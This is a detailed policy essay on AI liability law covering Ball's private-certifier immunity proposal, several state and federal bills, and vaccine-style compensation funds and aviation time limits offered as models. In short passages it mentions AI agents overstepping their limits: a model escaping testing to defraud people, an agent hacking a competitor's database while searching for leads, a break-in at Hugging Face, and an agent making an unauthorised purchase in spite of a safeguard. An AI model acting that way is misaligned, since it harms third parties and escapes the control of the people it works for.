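Courts set standards only after someone has suffered harm, and only in disputes that reach a judgment. Ball notes that most tort cases are dismissed or settled and so leave no precedent. Those that go to trial have produced very different awards for similar injuries. Randomly chosen jurors with no knowledge of the subject might therefore set the first real standard for securing a frontier model, in whichever case arrived first. Ball fears that one bad ruling could set American developers back by months while Chinese developers continue working.

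Plaintiffs also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese startup built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic and sold mainly to Westerners. If a business deployed Manus in a way that injured someone, Anthropic would be by far the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the accident. Developers of open-weight models have a different problem. A company can always guard a closed model more tightly than one it gives away, so a plaintiff could always name a precaution that the open release lacked, and negligence would become strict liability in practice.

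Ball's main argument is that people can misuse a general-purpose tool in too many ways for its seller to be liable for all of them. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company. A power company may be liable if it neglects a line and starts a fire, but not if a customer uses electricity to commit a crime. Intelligence has even more uses than electricity. Ball imagines a world where humans have the minds of apes until someone finds a spring whose water makes people intelligent, fences it off and sells the water. If the seller owed damages for all the harm people did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to stay in the business.

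The seller would have less to fear from negligence law than this story implies. A negligent company pays for foreseeable misuse only if reasonable care would have prevented it, and there may be no way to make the water useless to thieves. Phone companies are also an imperfect comparison, because they don't monitor what customers say. Ball's own list of safeguards for frontier developers includes monitoring for illicit requests and making models harder to trick. He wants specialists to judge whether developers have done these things well.

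A legislature could give that job to a government agency, as it has with drugs and aircraft. Ball thinks a single AI regulator would attract lobbying from every profession that AI threatens, including law, medicine and education, and that Congress would probably underfund it. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips. The controls have had support from both parties, yet the bureau lacks funds and relies on outdated computer systems. Private overseers could raise money more easily and adopt new technology sooner. Since he would make their oversight voluntary, he offers developers relief from lawsuits as a reason to accept it.

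The threat of lawsuits may also do little to prevent the worst harms. Ball's earlier essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, argues that managers tend to avoid thinking about extreme losses instead of paying to prevent them. An auditor can insist on a precaution even if managers never think about the lawsuit it might avert.

### Ball's private overseers

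Under Ball's proposal, a legislature creates a commission that licenses private bodies to oversee AI developers. A federal commission might include the heads of the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the White House science office, and appointees of Congress and the president. A state commission could include the state's attorney general and the leaders of its public research universities. The commission checks that each applicant has the necessary expertise and is independent of the industry, and it reviews each licence periodically. It has no general power to write rules for developers.

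The private bodies write the technical standards. Ideally there would be several, competing on cost and method, and some might specialise in open-weight models or in startups that sell agents. A developer chooses one, meets its standards and submits to a yearly audit. In return, nobody can sue the developer in tort over harm caused by someone else's misuse of its models.

Several kinds of claim survive:

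- claims that the developer was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent;
- claims over the developer's own use of a model, including one that escapes from a test and harms outsiders;
- ordinary claims against a company, such as those for workplace injuries;
- claims under statutes, such as civil rights and consumer protection laws.

The second exception would have preserved Hugging Face's claim against OpenAI. More than a year before the break-in, Ball wrote that few people would dispute a developer's liability if a model escaped from testing and began defrauding strangers. The case is harder if a customer asks an agent to find sales leads and the agent hacks a competitor's database. The customer has arguably not misused anything, so the competitor should still be able to sue the developer. The developer would presumably reply that giving the agent so much freedom was misuse, and a court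 would have to decide.

A developer can lose its protection in two ways. The private body can withdraw certification if the developer stops meeting its standards. The commission can also revoke the private body's licence for negligence, such as ignoring violations, and every developer it certified then loses protection at once. Ball includes this penalty to stop developers from all choosing the most lenient body. If two companies choose a lax body and one causes a disaster, the other also becomes open to lawsuits.

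The penalty may be too severe for the commission to use. If one body certified most of the leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits, including any that had done nothing wrong, so the commission might prefer a quiet warning. Ball doesn't say whether people injured before the revocation could then sue. The annual audit leaves another gap because, as he observes, developers adjust their models almost weekly. He expects private bodies to use AI agents for continuous monitoring, but his proposal requires only the annual audit.

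Ball suggests weaker shields that legislators could adopt if they think full immunity goes too far. The shield could apply only to incidents below a threshold, such as $500 million of property damage or a certain number of deaths. Above it, developers could have either no protection or a rebuttable presumption that they took reasonable care, which means a court would assume they did unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Alternatively, the presumption could replace full immunity and cover every tort claim, although Ball concedes that some developers might then decline to take part.

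Developers might well decline to adopt safety measures in exchange for a presumption that they took reasonable care, because a plaintiff suing for negligence must already prove that the developer was careless. The presumption would matter more if courts adopted Ramakrishnan's malfunction rule, which lets a jury infer carelessness from what a model did. Full immunity has a similar problem, because victims of misuse already struggle to trace their injuries to a model and to show that the developer should have foreseen a criminal's act. Immunity from lawsuits that rarely succeed is a small reward for submitting to audits. Conditional immunity would attract more developers if those outside the scheme faced strict liability. A legislature could combine the two policies, although they are usually rivals.

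### Whether the bills require safety or paperwork

California's SB 813 at first closely resembled Ball's plan. Its sponsor was Fathom, where Ball was a fellow, and Fathom hoped to become one of the private certifiers. Under the March 2025 version, the state's attorney general would have chosen the certifiers, and a developer could have defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified at the time of the injury. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) lists only one exception, for intentional misconduct. The shield was much broader than Ball's because it covered the model's own failures as well as misuse, and even reckless developers could have relied on it.

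To win certification, a developer had to exercise "heightened care" and follow best practices, but the bill let the certifiers decide what this meant. The attorney general could reject a certifier's plan but not change it, and each certifier would audit its own independence from the industry. If a certified model did significant harm, the attorney general could end the certifier's designation, but the developer could still have used the defence against people already injured. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis objected that immunity discourages care and forces victims to bear losses they did not cause. The California Chamber of Commerce and the state's trial lawyers both opposed the bill.

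By May 2025, a rebuttable presumption of reasonable care had replaced the immunity, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). The law that the governor signed on 9 September 2026 contains neither. Its text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to develop criteria for approving independent verification organisations. Developers don't have to hire one, but those that do may pay market rates as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the recognised standards is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the outcome.

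California has thus kept voluntary oversight but dropped immunity as the reward for it. If many developers hire these organisations anyway, perhaps to reassure customers or to have something to show a jury, then immunity was not needed to persuade them. If few do, Ball's argument will look stronger.

The US Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act, offers protection in return for disclosure. Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced it in June 2025. It would bar claims against a developer over errors its product makes when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses it to serve a client. To qualify, the developer must publish

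- a model card, which describes the product's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
- the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions and guiding documents that shape the product's behaviour; and
- clear guidance for professionals on the ways in which the product is known to fail.

The developer may redact trade secrets from the specification only if they are unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing. If it releases a new version or discovers a serious new kind of failure, it has 30 days to update the documents. If it misses that deadline, it loses its immunity for any harm the omission causes. The RISE Act overrides state law but does not protect developers from claims of recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud.

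These conditions require developers to be honest about a product but do not require the product to be safe. A developer could qualify after disclosing a high error rate, and the bill's definition of an error includes output that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm. The shield would therefore cover a good deal of ordinary negligence. Disclosure could still make products safer by influencing buyers. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, 2025) emphasises that professionals would keep their duty to check the system's output and take responsibility for their advice. A radiologist who might have to pay for a missed tumour has a reason to read the model card and choose a reliable product.

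The patient has less protection. Suppose a scanning tool misses one tumour in fifty, the developer discloses this in the model card, and a court finds that the radiologist acted reasonably in relying on the tool. The radiologist wasn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. The bill attracted little support. AIP's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025* (2025), a legislative tracker from the American Institute of Physics, shows no cosponsors and no action after the bill was introduced.

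Illinois considered a shield for much larger harms. State Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. OpenAI supported it, which PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* describes as a notable shift for a company that had mostly fought restrictive bills. The bill would protect developers from liability for "critical harms" if training their model takes more than 10²⁶ computing operations or costs more than $100 million in computing. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion of property damage. The model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through someone making or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that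 would be a crime if a person did it.

A developer would owe nothing for such a disaster, provided that it had not caused it intentionally or recklessly and had

- published a safety and security protocol and followed it before releasing the model; and
- published a report at the time of release that summarised its risk assessments and how it had addressed the risks.

Following a protocol requires more than paperwork, but the developer writes the protocol itself. The protocol must describe the levels of risk the developer watches for and give an "illustrative summary" of what the developer may do when a model reaches them, but it need not include a promise to delay a dangerous model. The developer must also disclose whether outsiders will assess the risks, but it can answer that they will not. If it neglected promised monitoring after releasing a model, it would keep its immunity unless the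 neglect was reckless. It could redact trade secrets from both documents, and it could skip them if it did not reasonably foresee that a new model would differ materially in capability or risk from one it had already evaluated.

Under Illinois's SB 3444, a developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by letting a federal agency test its models. Federal testing would add outside scrutiny, but immunity wouldn't depend on the results. Vaccine and aircraft makers, by contrast, already needed a federal agency's approval to sell their products when Congress limited their liability. The bill might not have led large developers to publish more than they already did, because California law requires them to publish and implement a safety framework, and the bill accepts compliance with another state's substantially similar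 rules.

The bill's thresholds are nearly the same as those in the Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, which makes developers strictly liable for the disasters that SB 3444 would excuse. Ball, by contrast, suggests weakening or removing protection when the damage is large. Under SB 3444, families could sue a careless developer for negligence if its agent killed 99 people, but not if it killed 100. Supporters could argue that lawsuits deter catastrophes poorly because no developer could pay for the largest ones. That is a reason to add other safeguards, but not to excuse a company from paying for a billion-dollar loss it can afford.

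The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page shows that the Senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May 2026. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, legislators instead passed SB 315, which requires annual outside audits and lets the attorney general enforce the rules but gives victims no new right to sue. They did not have to offer immunity in order to require audits. Ball's case for rewarding companies that adopt voluntary standards is weaker where a legislature is willing to make those standards compulsory, though he might doubt that a state can keep them up to date.

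| Proposal | What earns protection | Claims it bars | Conduct it does not protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball's proposal | Meeting a private body's standards, with yearly audits | Harm from misuse by others | Recklessness, deceit, gross negligence |
| SB 813, March 2025 version | Certification for heightened care | Personal injury and property damage | Intentional misconduct |
| RISE Act | Publishing and updating technical documents | Errors when professionals use the product | Recklessness, wilful misconduct, fraud |
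| SB 3444 | Publishing a safety protocol and report, and following the protocol until release | Catastrophic harm | Intent, recklessness |

### The dispute of September 2026

On 15 September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the House Financial Services Committee that AI labs were asking for a liability exemption and should not get one. He said the labs wanted to slow down together, but only if the government gave them "a waiver on liability" (FedScoop, *Treasury's Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, 2026). He repeated the accusation on CNBC six days later. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) quotes remarks in which he described labs that warn of a 10% chance of destroying the world and then ask the government for a "liability shield".

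Bessent was apparently responding to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published a few days earlier. Amodei proposed that frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He warned that some of this coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. In a passage quoted by FedScoop, he called for the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

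The legal difficulty was antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. An agreement to develop products more slowly can look like a cartel, even if its purpose is safety. Felstead (2026) had written in March, in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, that labs wanted to work together to prevent catastrophe but feared antitrust liability. A waiver would let companies discuss safety without that fear. People injured by a model could still sue its developer, so Bessent was wrong if he meant that Amodei had asked for immunity from tort liability.

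The fear of antitrust suits proved justified almost at once. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI under the Sherman Act, the main federal antitrust statute, alleging that the companies had agreed to slow AI. The complaint relies on the companies' public statements. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that these include Amodei's remark about needing a waiver and a statement by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that his company would not wait for one. Bessent told CNBC that the labs could slow down whenever they wanted. Any one of them could do so alone, at the risk of falling behind, but agreeing to slow down together exposes them to this kind of lawsuit.

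His accusation better fits OpenAI's support for SB 3444, because that bill would have limited tort liability. FedScoop mentions this support alongside Amodei's request. But SB 3444 was a state bill that had stalled in May, and OpenAI's support for it does not show that the labs were asking Congress for the same protection in September.

Anthropic had asked for stricter rules. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, from June 2026, proposed letting the government block dangerous models and impose civil penalties based on a company's worldwide revenue. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) set out five principles for legislation, none of which was a liability shield: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators inside companies, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier.

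## The case for a no-fault fund on the vaccine model

Conditional immunity can leave a victim with nobody to sue and no compensation. Under the RISE Act, this could happen to a patient whose radiologist reasonably relied on a faulty scanning tool. A no-fault fund would pay that patient without requiring proof that anyone was careless. Supporters think such a fund suits AI because victims can rarely find out what went wrong inside a model, and because developers would pay a predictable levy instead of unpredictable damages. They usually cite the vaccine programme that Congress created in 1986, when lawsuits were driving manufacturers out of the market.

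### How the 1986 Act compensates people

Under the National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, people with vaccine injuries must claim against the federal government before suing the manufacturer. Compensation comes from an excise tax of 75 cents on each dose, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The programme covers 16 vaccines. When the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends a new vaccine for routine use in children or pregnant women, the health secretary has two years to add it. The fund cannot pay for injuries from that vaccine until Congress also taxes it.

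A claimant files a petition against the health secretary in the US Court of Federal Claims, where one of up to eight special masters decides it. Special masters work much like judges, but without a jury. The U.S. Code's *Petitions for compensation* bars anyone from suing a manufacturer or vaccinator for more than $1,000 without filing a petition first. It also requires that the injury's effects lasted more than six months, led to surgery in hospital, or caused death.

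The claimant's main advantage is the Vaccine Injury Table, which lists injuries for each vaccine and the time within which the first symptom must appear. These entries come from the original table in the U.S. Congress' *Public Health Service Act* (2021):

| Vaccine | Injury | First symptom within |
|---|---|---|
| Whooping cough (DTP) | Anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction | 24 hours |
| Whooping cough (DTP) | Encephalopathy, an injury to the brain | 3 days |
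| Measles, mumps or rubella | Encephalopathy | 15 days |
| Oral polio | Paralytic polio, normal immune system | 30 days |
| Oral polio | Paralytic polio, weak immune system | 6 months |
| Oral polio | Paralytic polio in someone who caught it from a vaccinated person | No limit |

If the injury and its timing match an entry in the Vaccine Injury Table, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it. The government can rebut the presumption by proving that something else, such as an infection or a birth injury, more likely caused it. It can't rely on an unknown cause, so the claimant wins if doctors can't explain the injury.

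Anyone whose injury is not in the Vaccine Injury Table, or appeared too late to qualify under it, must prove causation. Courts ask for a medical theory connecting the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. Claimants to a no-fault fund therefore don't have to prove carelessness, but they may still face a long dispute over causation.

The health secretary can add injuries to the vaccine injury table or remove them by regulation, after at least 180 days of public comment and a review by an advisory commission. In 2017 the secretary added shoulder injuries from vaccination. A January 2021 rule removed them, but the secretary later rescinded it. The Congressional Research Service mentions press speculation that the secretary may try to add autism. An AI fund with a similar table would give some official the same power to decide who gets paid, and developers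 and victims' groups would both lobby that official.

Awards cover lost earnings and the medical and care costs that insurance doesn't pay. The Act allows up to $250,000 for pain and suffering, sets the payment for a death at $250,000, and bars punitive damages. The fund pays the claimant's lawyer, often even when the claim fails, and the lawyer may not charge the claimant anything more.

Once the court enters judgment, the claimant must either accept the award and lose the right to sue the manufacturer, or reject the judgment, giving up any award but keeping the right to sue in an ordinary court. A claimant can also withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. Justice Stephen Breyer (2011) cited a government figure that 99.8% of successful claimants accept their awards. Most people who go on to sue have therefore lost in the programme, often because a special master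 decided that the vaccine did not cause the injury.

### What lawsuits remain after *Bruesewitz*

In 1992, six-month-old Hannah Bruesewitz began having seizures within 24 hours of a whooping cough vaccination. A special master denied her claim. Her parents rejected the judgment and sued the manufacturer in Pennsylvania, arguing that the vaccine's design was defective. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled 6–2 that the 1986 Act bars all claims over a vaccine's design.

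The case depended on the meaning of "unavoidable." The Act protects manufacturers from liability for side effects that were "unavoidable even though the vaccine was properly prepared" and carried proper warnings. In the majority opinion, Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that a different vaccine could always have avoided a side effect, so the word would mean nothing unless courts took the existing design as given. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, thought a manufacturer should have to show in each case that its design made the side effect unavoidable. She read the Act as drawing on an older rule that excused a product only if no feasible alternative would have been safer without harming its cost or usefulness.

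Injured people can still sue over a badly made batch or an inadequate warning, but warning claims are difficult. Under the U.S. Code's *Standards of responsibility*, a court presumes that a warning was adequate if the manufacturer followed federal rules. The plaintiff can overcome this by showing that the manufacturer committed fraud or wrongfully withheld information, or with clear and convincing evidence that it was careless. A plaintiff cannot win merely because the manufacturer warned the doctor and not the patient. A manufacturer that followed federal rules owes punitive damages only for fraud, withholding safety information or other illegal conduct.

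The same rule would protect AI developers more than it protects vaccine makers, because most claims about a model's behaviour would concern its design. Scalia was willing to give up design lawsuits because he thought federal agencies could replace them. The Food and Drug Administration licenses each vaccine and can revoke the licence, a national programme promotes safer designs, and doctors and manufacturers must report side effects. Sotomayor considered this insufficient and warned of a "regulatory vacuum" in which nobody would ensure that manufacturers kept improving their designs. Her objection is much stronger for frontier AI, which has no equivalent of the licence.

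### Wider immunity under the PREP Act

Congress gave manufacturers broader protection in the Public Readiness and Emergency Preparedness (PREP) Act of 2005. The health secretary can declare an emergency and name the vaccines, drugs and tests the Act covers. Companies and people who supply or administer them are then generally immune from suits for damages, as the Congressional Research Service's *The PREP Act and COVID-19, Part 1* explains. The declaration for COVID-19 took effect on 4 February 2020.

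This immunity extends to claims over design and to many kinds of loss. The U.S. Code's *Targeted liability protections for pandemic and epidemic products and security countermeasures* includes emotional injury, fear of injury, property damage and interruption of business. The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by wilful misconduct. The law firm Sandberg Phoenix quotes the definition, which requires a defendant to have acted

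- with the deliberate aim of doing something wrongful;
- in the knowledge that neither the law nor the facts justified it; and
- despite an evident danger so serious that the harm was very likely to exceed the benefit.

A plaintiff must prove all three, so a merely reckless manufacturer is shielded from liability. Even Illinois's SB 3444 would have left reckless AI developers open to lawsuits.

The PREP Act's fund is much narrower than its immunity. The fund pays only for deaths and serious injuries that a covered product directly causes. A business that loses money, or a person with a less serious injury, can neither sue for negligence nor claim from the fund. Someone whose claim fails cannot then sue for negligence, whereas a claimant under the 1986 Act may at least try. Congress designed these rules for emergencies in which delay could kill many people. A permanent AI law modeled on the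 PREP Act would leave most victims of fraud or hacking without compensation, since their losses are financial.

### Three proposals for AI

Tran (2025), in *Bridging Liability Gaps in the Age of AI*, proposes a taxpayer-financed compensation fund for regulatory sandboxes, programmes that let companies test new technology in the real world under supervision, with exemptions from some of the usual rules. People harmed by a test could claim without proving carelessness or a defect. Tran suggests the fund might operate alongside strict liability, but leaves open whether it should eventually replace lawsuits.

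The best argument for the scheme is that a government which designs a sandbox and relaxes the rules helps create the risk, and so owes something to the people it exposes. Tran adds that a fund would spare small companies, especially in poorer countries, from liabilities they cannot afford. It would also spare victims from having to explain an opaque system to a court. A sandbox usefully resembles a vaccine programme in that the regulator knows which products are on trial and when. But Tran's proposal leaves out the tax that pays for the American vaccine fund. A company that contributes nothing and cannot be sued has no financial reason to be careful, so the scheme's effect on safety depends largely on who pays for the fund, which Tran leaves open.

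*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), written for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes an industry-financed fund as one of three approaches. Someone harmed by an AI agent would have to show only that the harm happened and belonged to a category on a payment schedule. Haykel suggests starting with a narrow pilot, such as one for unauthorised spending by agents that handle money. In February 2025, OpenAI's Operator agent spent $31.43 of a reporter's money on eggs without permission, despite a safeguard meant to prevent this. The pilot would have a minimum loss, which might exclude a claim that small. A larger unauthorised purchase would suit a fund well, because the receipt would give the amount and the agent's log should show whether the customer approved it.

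A pure version of this fund would replace lawsuits. Haykel thinks a hybrid would be more practical and gives two American examples. No-fault car insurance, which twelve states use, still allows lawsuits over severe injuries. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund pays victims when the polluter can't or won't, and then tries to recover the money from the polluter. Haykel also suggests that developers could earn immunity by both submitting to audits and joining a fund. This combination would fill the main gap in the conditional immunity bills.

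Haykel foresees several difficulties. Nobody has enough data on losses to set the contributions. If membership were voluntary, the safest developers might leave to avoid subsidising the others. Any developer might also spend less on safety if a common fund paid for its mistakes. A compulsory levy would stop developers from leaving, and a national system for reporting AI incidents would gradually supply the data, but the weaker incentive for safety is harder to fix.

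Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, argues for pooling compensation across borders but does not design a particular fund. Suppose a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives patients false information. A local court may hold the company liable, but the American developer's responsibility is uncertain. An international fund could pay victims wherever they live. During the pandemic, no-fault programmes linked to COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, covered people even in conflict zones and countries with weak courts.

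Tran leaves open who should finance such a fund but points to nuclear power, where private insurance pays first, then national funds, then governments jointly. The paper raises a strong objection to relying on taxpayers. Vaccination protects the wider public as well as the recipient, but companies develop AI mainly for profit, so public money could cover their losses while they kept the gains. Claimants would be third parties and would not have to prove fault, but governments would first have to agree on what counts as an AI incident and which company to hold responsible. Nuclear treaties direct every claim to the reactor's operator, but a small company running someone else's model could not bear comparable liability.

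| Scheme | Who pays | Who may claim | What they must prove | Lawsuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 Act | A tax on each dose | People injured by listed vaccines | A match with the table, or causation | Allowed after a petition, but not over design |
| Sandbox fund (2025) | Taxpayers | People harmed by supervised tests | Harm from the test, but no fault or defect | Undecided |
| Fund for agent harms (2025) | Industry | Victims of AI agents | Harm in a covered category | Replaced, or kept in a hybrid |
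| Cross-border fund (2026) | Undecided, perhaps insurers, then governments | Third parties | An AI incident, but no fault | Undecided |

None of the AI proposals includes anything as exact as the vaccine table. Under Haykel's proposal, the administrator would verify only the harm and its category, but a financial loss or business interruption can have many causes besides AI.

### Writing a table entry for AI

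A table works when an injury that matches an entry probably came from the listed product. Let *c* be the number of matching injuries that the product causes, and *b* the number that would have happened anyway. The share of matching claims in which the product was really to blame is

*c / (c + b)*

The presumption is right more often than not if *c* is larger than *b*. Few people have a severe allergic reaction on any given day, so a 24-hour limit keeps *b* very small for anaphylaxis. A one-year limit would include many unrelated reactions.

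Vaccinations are also well documented. The U.S. Code requires whoever gives a listed vaccine to record the date, the manufacturer and the lot number, so a claimant can usually prove which product was involved before any medical dispute begins.

A first draft of an entry for wrong medical answers might cover people who die or are permanently disabled by a heart attack within three days of a chatbot advising them that their chest pain needs no urgent care. Suppose this happens to 500 people, and prompt treatment would have prevented the death or disability of 100 of them. Then *c* is 100 and *b* is 400, so the fund would pay all 500 people even though the presumption is right for only 20% of them.

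The vaccine programme's rebuttal rule lets the government defeat a claim by proving that an unrelated illness was principally responsible for the injury. When bad advice from an AI delays treatment, the illness is always the immediate cause of the injury, so the government could defeat nearly every such claim. A fair rule would depend on whether earlier treatment would have helped, but claimants would then face a medical dispute much like the one in an ordinary lawsuit.

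A narrower entry works better, such as poisoning within 24 hours of a chatbot's advice to take more than the maximum dose on a drug's approved label. Few people would take that dose by chance, so *b* is small, and a saved conversation proves what the chatbot said. The special master would still have to decide whether the product made a mistake, which the vaccine programme doesn't require, but could do so easily by comparing the advice with the label. An AI table could therefore list particular medical errors, but hardly medical advice in general.

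For a cyberattack, an entry might cover repair costs and lost income in the 30 days after an AI agent enters a computer system without permission. The victim can see the damage but may not know that an agent was involved, let alone whose it was. Even the developer may not notice at first, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. If the fund paid claims for every break-in that looked automated, it would also cover attacks by human hackers using ordinary software.

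The entry becomes workable if it requires a developer's log showing that its agent entered the claimant's system. The log would serve the same purpose as a vaccine's lot number. The fund could then presume that the intrusion caused the outages and repairs of the next 30 days, so the victim would not have to make a difficult technical argument. A legislature that wanted such a table would first have to make developers keep their logs, search them and disclose what they found. Even then, the entry would not cover attacks that use an open-weight model on a private computer, because the developer would have no log.

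The fund would also need a rule on misuse. Paying whenever a thief used an AI agent would make it a general insurer against cybercrime, but refusing would turn away victims who have little hope of recovering anything from the thief. The 1986 Act at least provides a precedent for paying bystanders, since someone who caught polio from a vaccinated person can claim compensation.

Cyberattacks also differ from vaccine injuries in scale. A flaw in a widely used agent could damage thousands of businesses in the same week, and a single large company might lose far more than the $250,000 the Act allows for pain and suffering or for a death. The fund could limit its payments for each incident, but victims who had lost the right to sue would then bear the rest of their losses.

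Table entries would have to describe conduct, such as accessing a system without permission, rather than particular versions of a model. Developers change their models almost weekly, as Ball observed, and revising the vaccine table requires at least 180 days of public comment, so an entry written for one version would be out of date before it took effect.

### Levies that reward care

The vaccine tax is flat, so a manufacturer pays 75 cents a dose however safe its product is. In the invented case from the first section, a flat levy of $40 million led the developer to omit the safeguard, while a perfectly rated levy kept the model off the market. A levy between these can avoid both results. If *S* is the levy in millions of dollars on a model with the safeguard and *U* the levy on one without it, a safe release requires

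*S < 20* and *U − S > 40*

The first condition ensures that the developer still profits after buying the safeguard, and the second ensures that it saves more on the levy than the safeguard costs. With levies of $15 million and $60 million, the developer would earn $5 million from a safe release and nothing from an unsafe one. Society would get its $120 million. But the fund would collect only $15 million to cover $40 million of expected harm, so taxpayers or customers would have to supply the other $25 million. Tran's objection to public funding applies too, although the public gets good value for the money in this example.

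The fund must also be able to tell safe developers from dangerous ones. For small, frequent harms, it could use each developer's claims record. If a developer normally has 400 valid claims a year for unauthorised purchases, chance will usually move the total by only about 20, so a rival of the same size with 600 is almost certainly less careful.

A developer's record is much less useful for judging its risk of causing a catastrophe. In the invented case, each release has a 4% chance of disaster with the safeguard and a 10% chance without it. After ten such releases, a developer that always used the safeguard would have a 66% chance of having had no disaster, and one that never used it would still have a 35% chance. The fund could assess developers' risk sooner by counting near misses, as Weil wanted courts to do, but a levy that rose with each reported near miss would give developers a reason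 not to report them.

A tax per dose makes sense for vaccines because doses of the same vaccine carry similar risks. AI requests vary more, since asking for a recipe is less risky than giving an agent control of a company's servers. Some of these differences are easier to observe than others, and a fund could charge more for systems that can spend money or run code on other people's computers. This would discourage developers from granting such powers carelessly, although it wouldn't reward a developer for making an equally powerful agent safer.

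The oil spill fund's method would do more to preserve incentives. An AI fund could pay victims quickly and then sue the developer, combining many small claims that no individual could afford to bring. The 1986 Act gives the vaccine fund a similar right by transferring a claimant's legal rights to it, up to the amount it has paid. After *Bruesewitz*, however, the claimant has no design claim to transfer. Letting an AI fund bring design claims would remove most of the protection developers would want in return for a levy. Scalia made this point about vaccines, arguing that a tax would hardly have coaxed manufacturers back if their design liability had not changed. A legislature that mainly wants to pay victims should therefore let the fund recover its money from developers. It has reason to give up that right only if developers would otherwise withdraw products society needs.

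## The case for a time limit on claims, as for light aircraft

Congress shielded makers of light aircraft from most claims over aircraft more than 18 years old, but did not create a compensation fund. Nobody appears to have proposed a similar law for AI, whose main purpose would be to end developers' liability some years after a model's release. The case for one rests on the comparison with aircraft, although one AI bill and a new European directive do contain time limits.

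### What the 1994 Act bars

The U.S. *General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994* sets an 18-year limit on claims against aircraft manufacturers. It covers aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration has certified to carry fewer than 20 passengers, unless the aircraft was flying a scheduled passenger service when the accident happened. Private planes and sightseeing helicopters both qualify. The 18 years begin when the manufacturer delivers the aircraft to its first buyer or to a dealer. If someone later replaces a part, a new 18-year period begins for claims that the new part caused an accident. The Act protects companies only as manufacturers, so victims can still sue a careless pilot, mechanic or operator. It overrides any state law that would allow a later claim.

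It also preserves four kinds of claim, however old the aircraft is:

- claims for people who were not aboard, such as someone on the ground;
- claims for passengers who were travelling to receive treatment in a medical or other emergency;
- claims under a written warranty; and
- claims that the manufacturer knowingly misled the FAA, or withheld information the FAA required, and that this caused the harm.

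A statute of repose is harsher than a statute of limitations. Courts can extend a limitations period if something prevented the victim from suing, but a statute of repose ends the right to sue, whatever the victim knew. The Department of Justice's 2001 brief in *Kathy Lyons v. Agusta S.P.A* concerns a crash that killed three people in California in November 1993. One victim's family sued before the Act took effect in August 1994 and kept its claim. The other two families sued in November 1994, within a year of the crash, and lost because the aircraft dated from 1970.

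The exception for concealment is hard to use. *Moore v. Hawker Beechcraft Corporation* (Delaware Superior Court, 2011) concerned an aircraft delivered in 1970 that crashed in 2007, killing the pilot. Both sides accepted that a defect in the wing-flap mechanism had made the flaps move unevenly. The pilot's family argued that the manufacturer had hidden this danger from the FAA, citing about 107 reports of problems in service. But they had to prove that the manufacturer knowingly withheld material information that the FAA required, and that withholding it caused the crash. Their expert could not name a specific fact withheld when the FAA certified the flaps, and the court ruled for the manufacturer.

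The same exception would achieve little for AI unless developers had a duty to report dangers to a regulator. Without that duty, a developer that kept quiet about a flaw would not be withholding information the law required it to disclose.

### Why liability might end with time

Aircraft last for decades, and their makers carried the risk of claims for just as long. AIN (2024), an aviation news service, reports that manufacturers facing a slump in sales could no longer afford the liability for aircraft more than 40 years old. Suppose a company sold 1,000 aircraft a year for 30 years but now sells only 100 a year. If each old aircraft costs it an average of $500 a year in claims, all 30,000 cost it $15 million a year, or $150,000 for every new one it sells. It can't charge the original buyers more, and it can't easily pass the cost on to new buyers, because a competitor without old aircraft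 to answer for can undercut it.

The manufacturer also has little control over an old aircraft. The aircraft owners' association AOPA puts the average age of the American light aircraft fleet at about 28 years, but describes an old aircraft as newer parts attached to an old airframe. Courts have said that 18 years of flying should normally reveal any serious design defect. Without a time limit, a jury might also judge a 1970s design by the safety standards of the 1990s.

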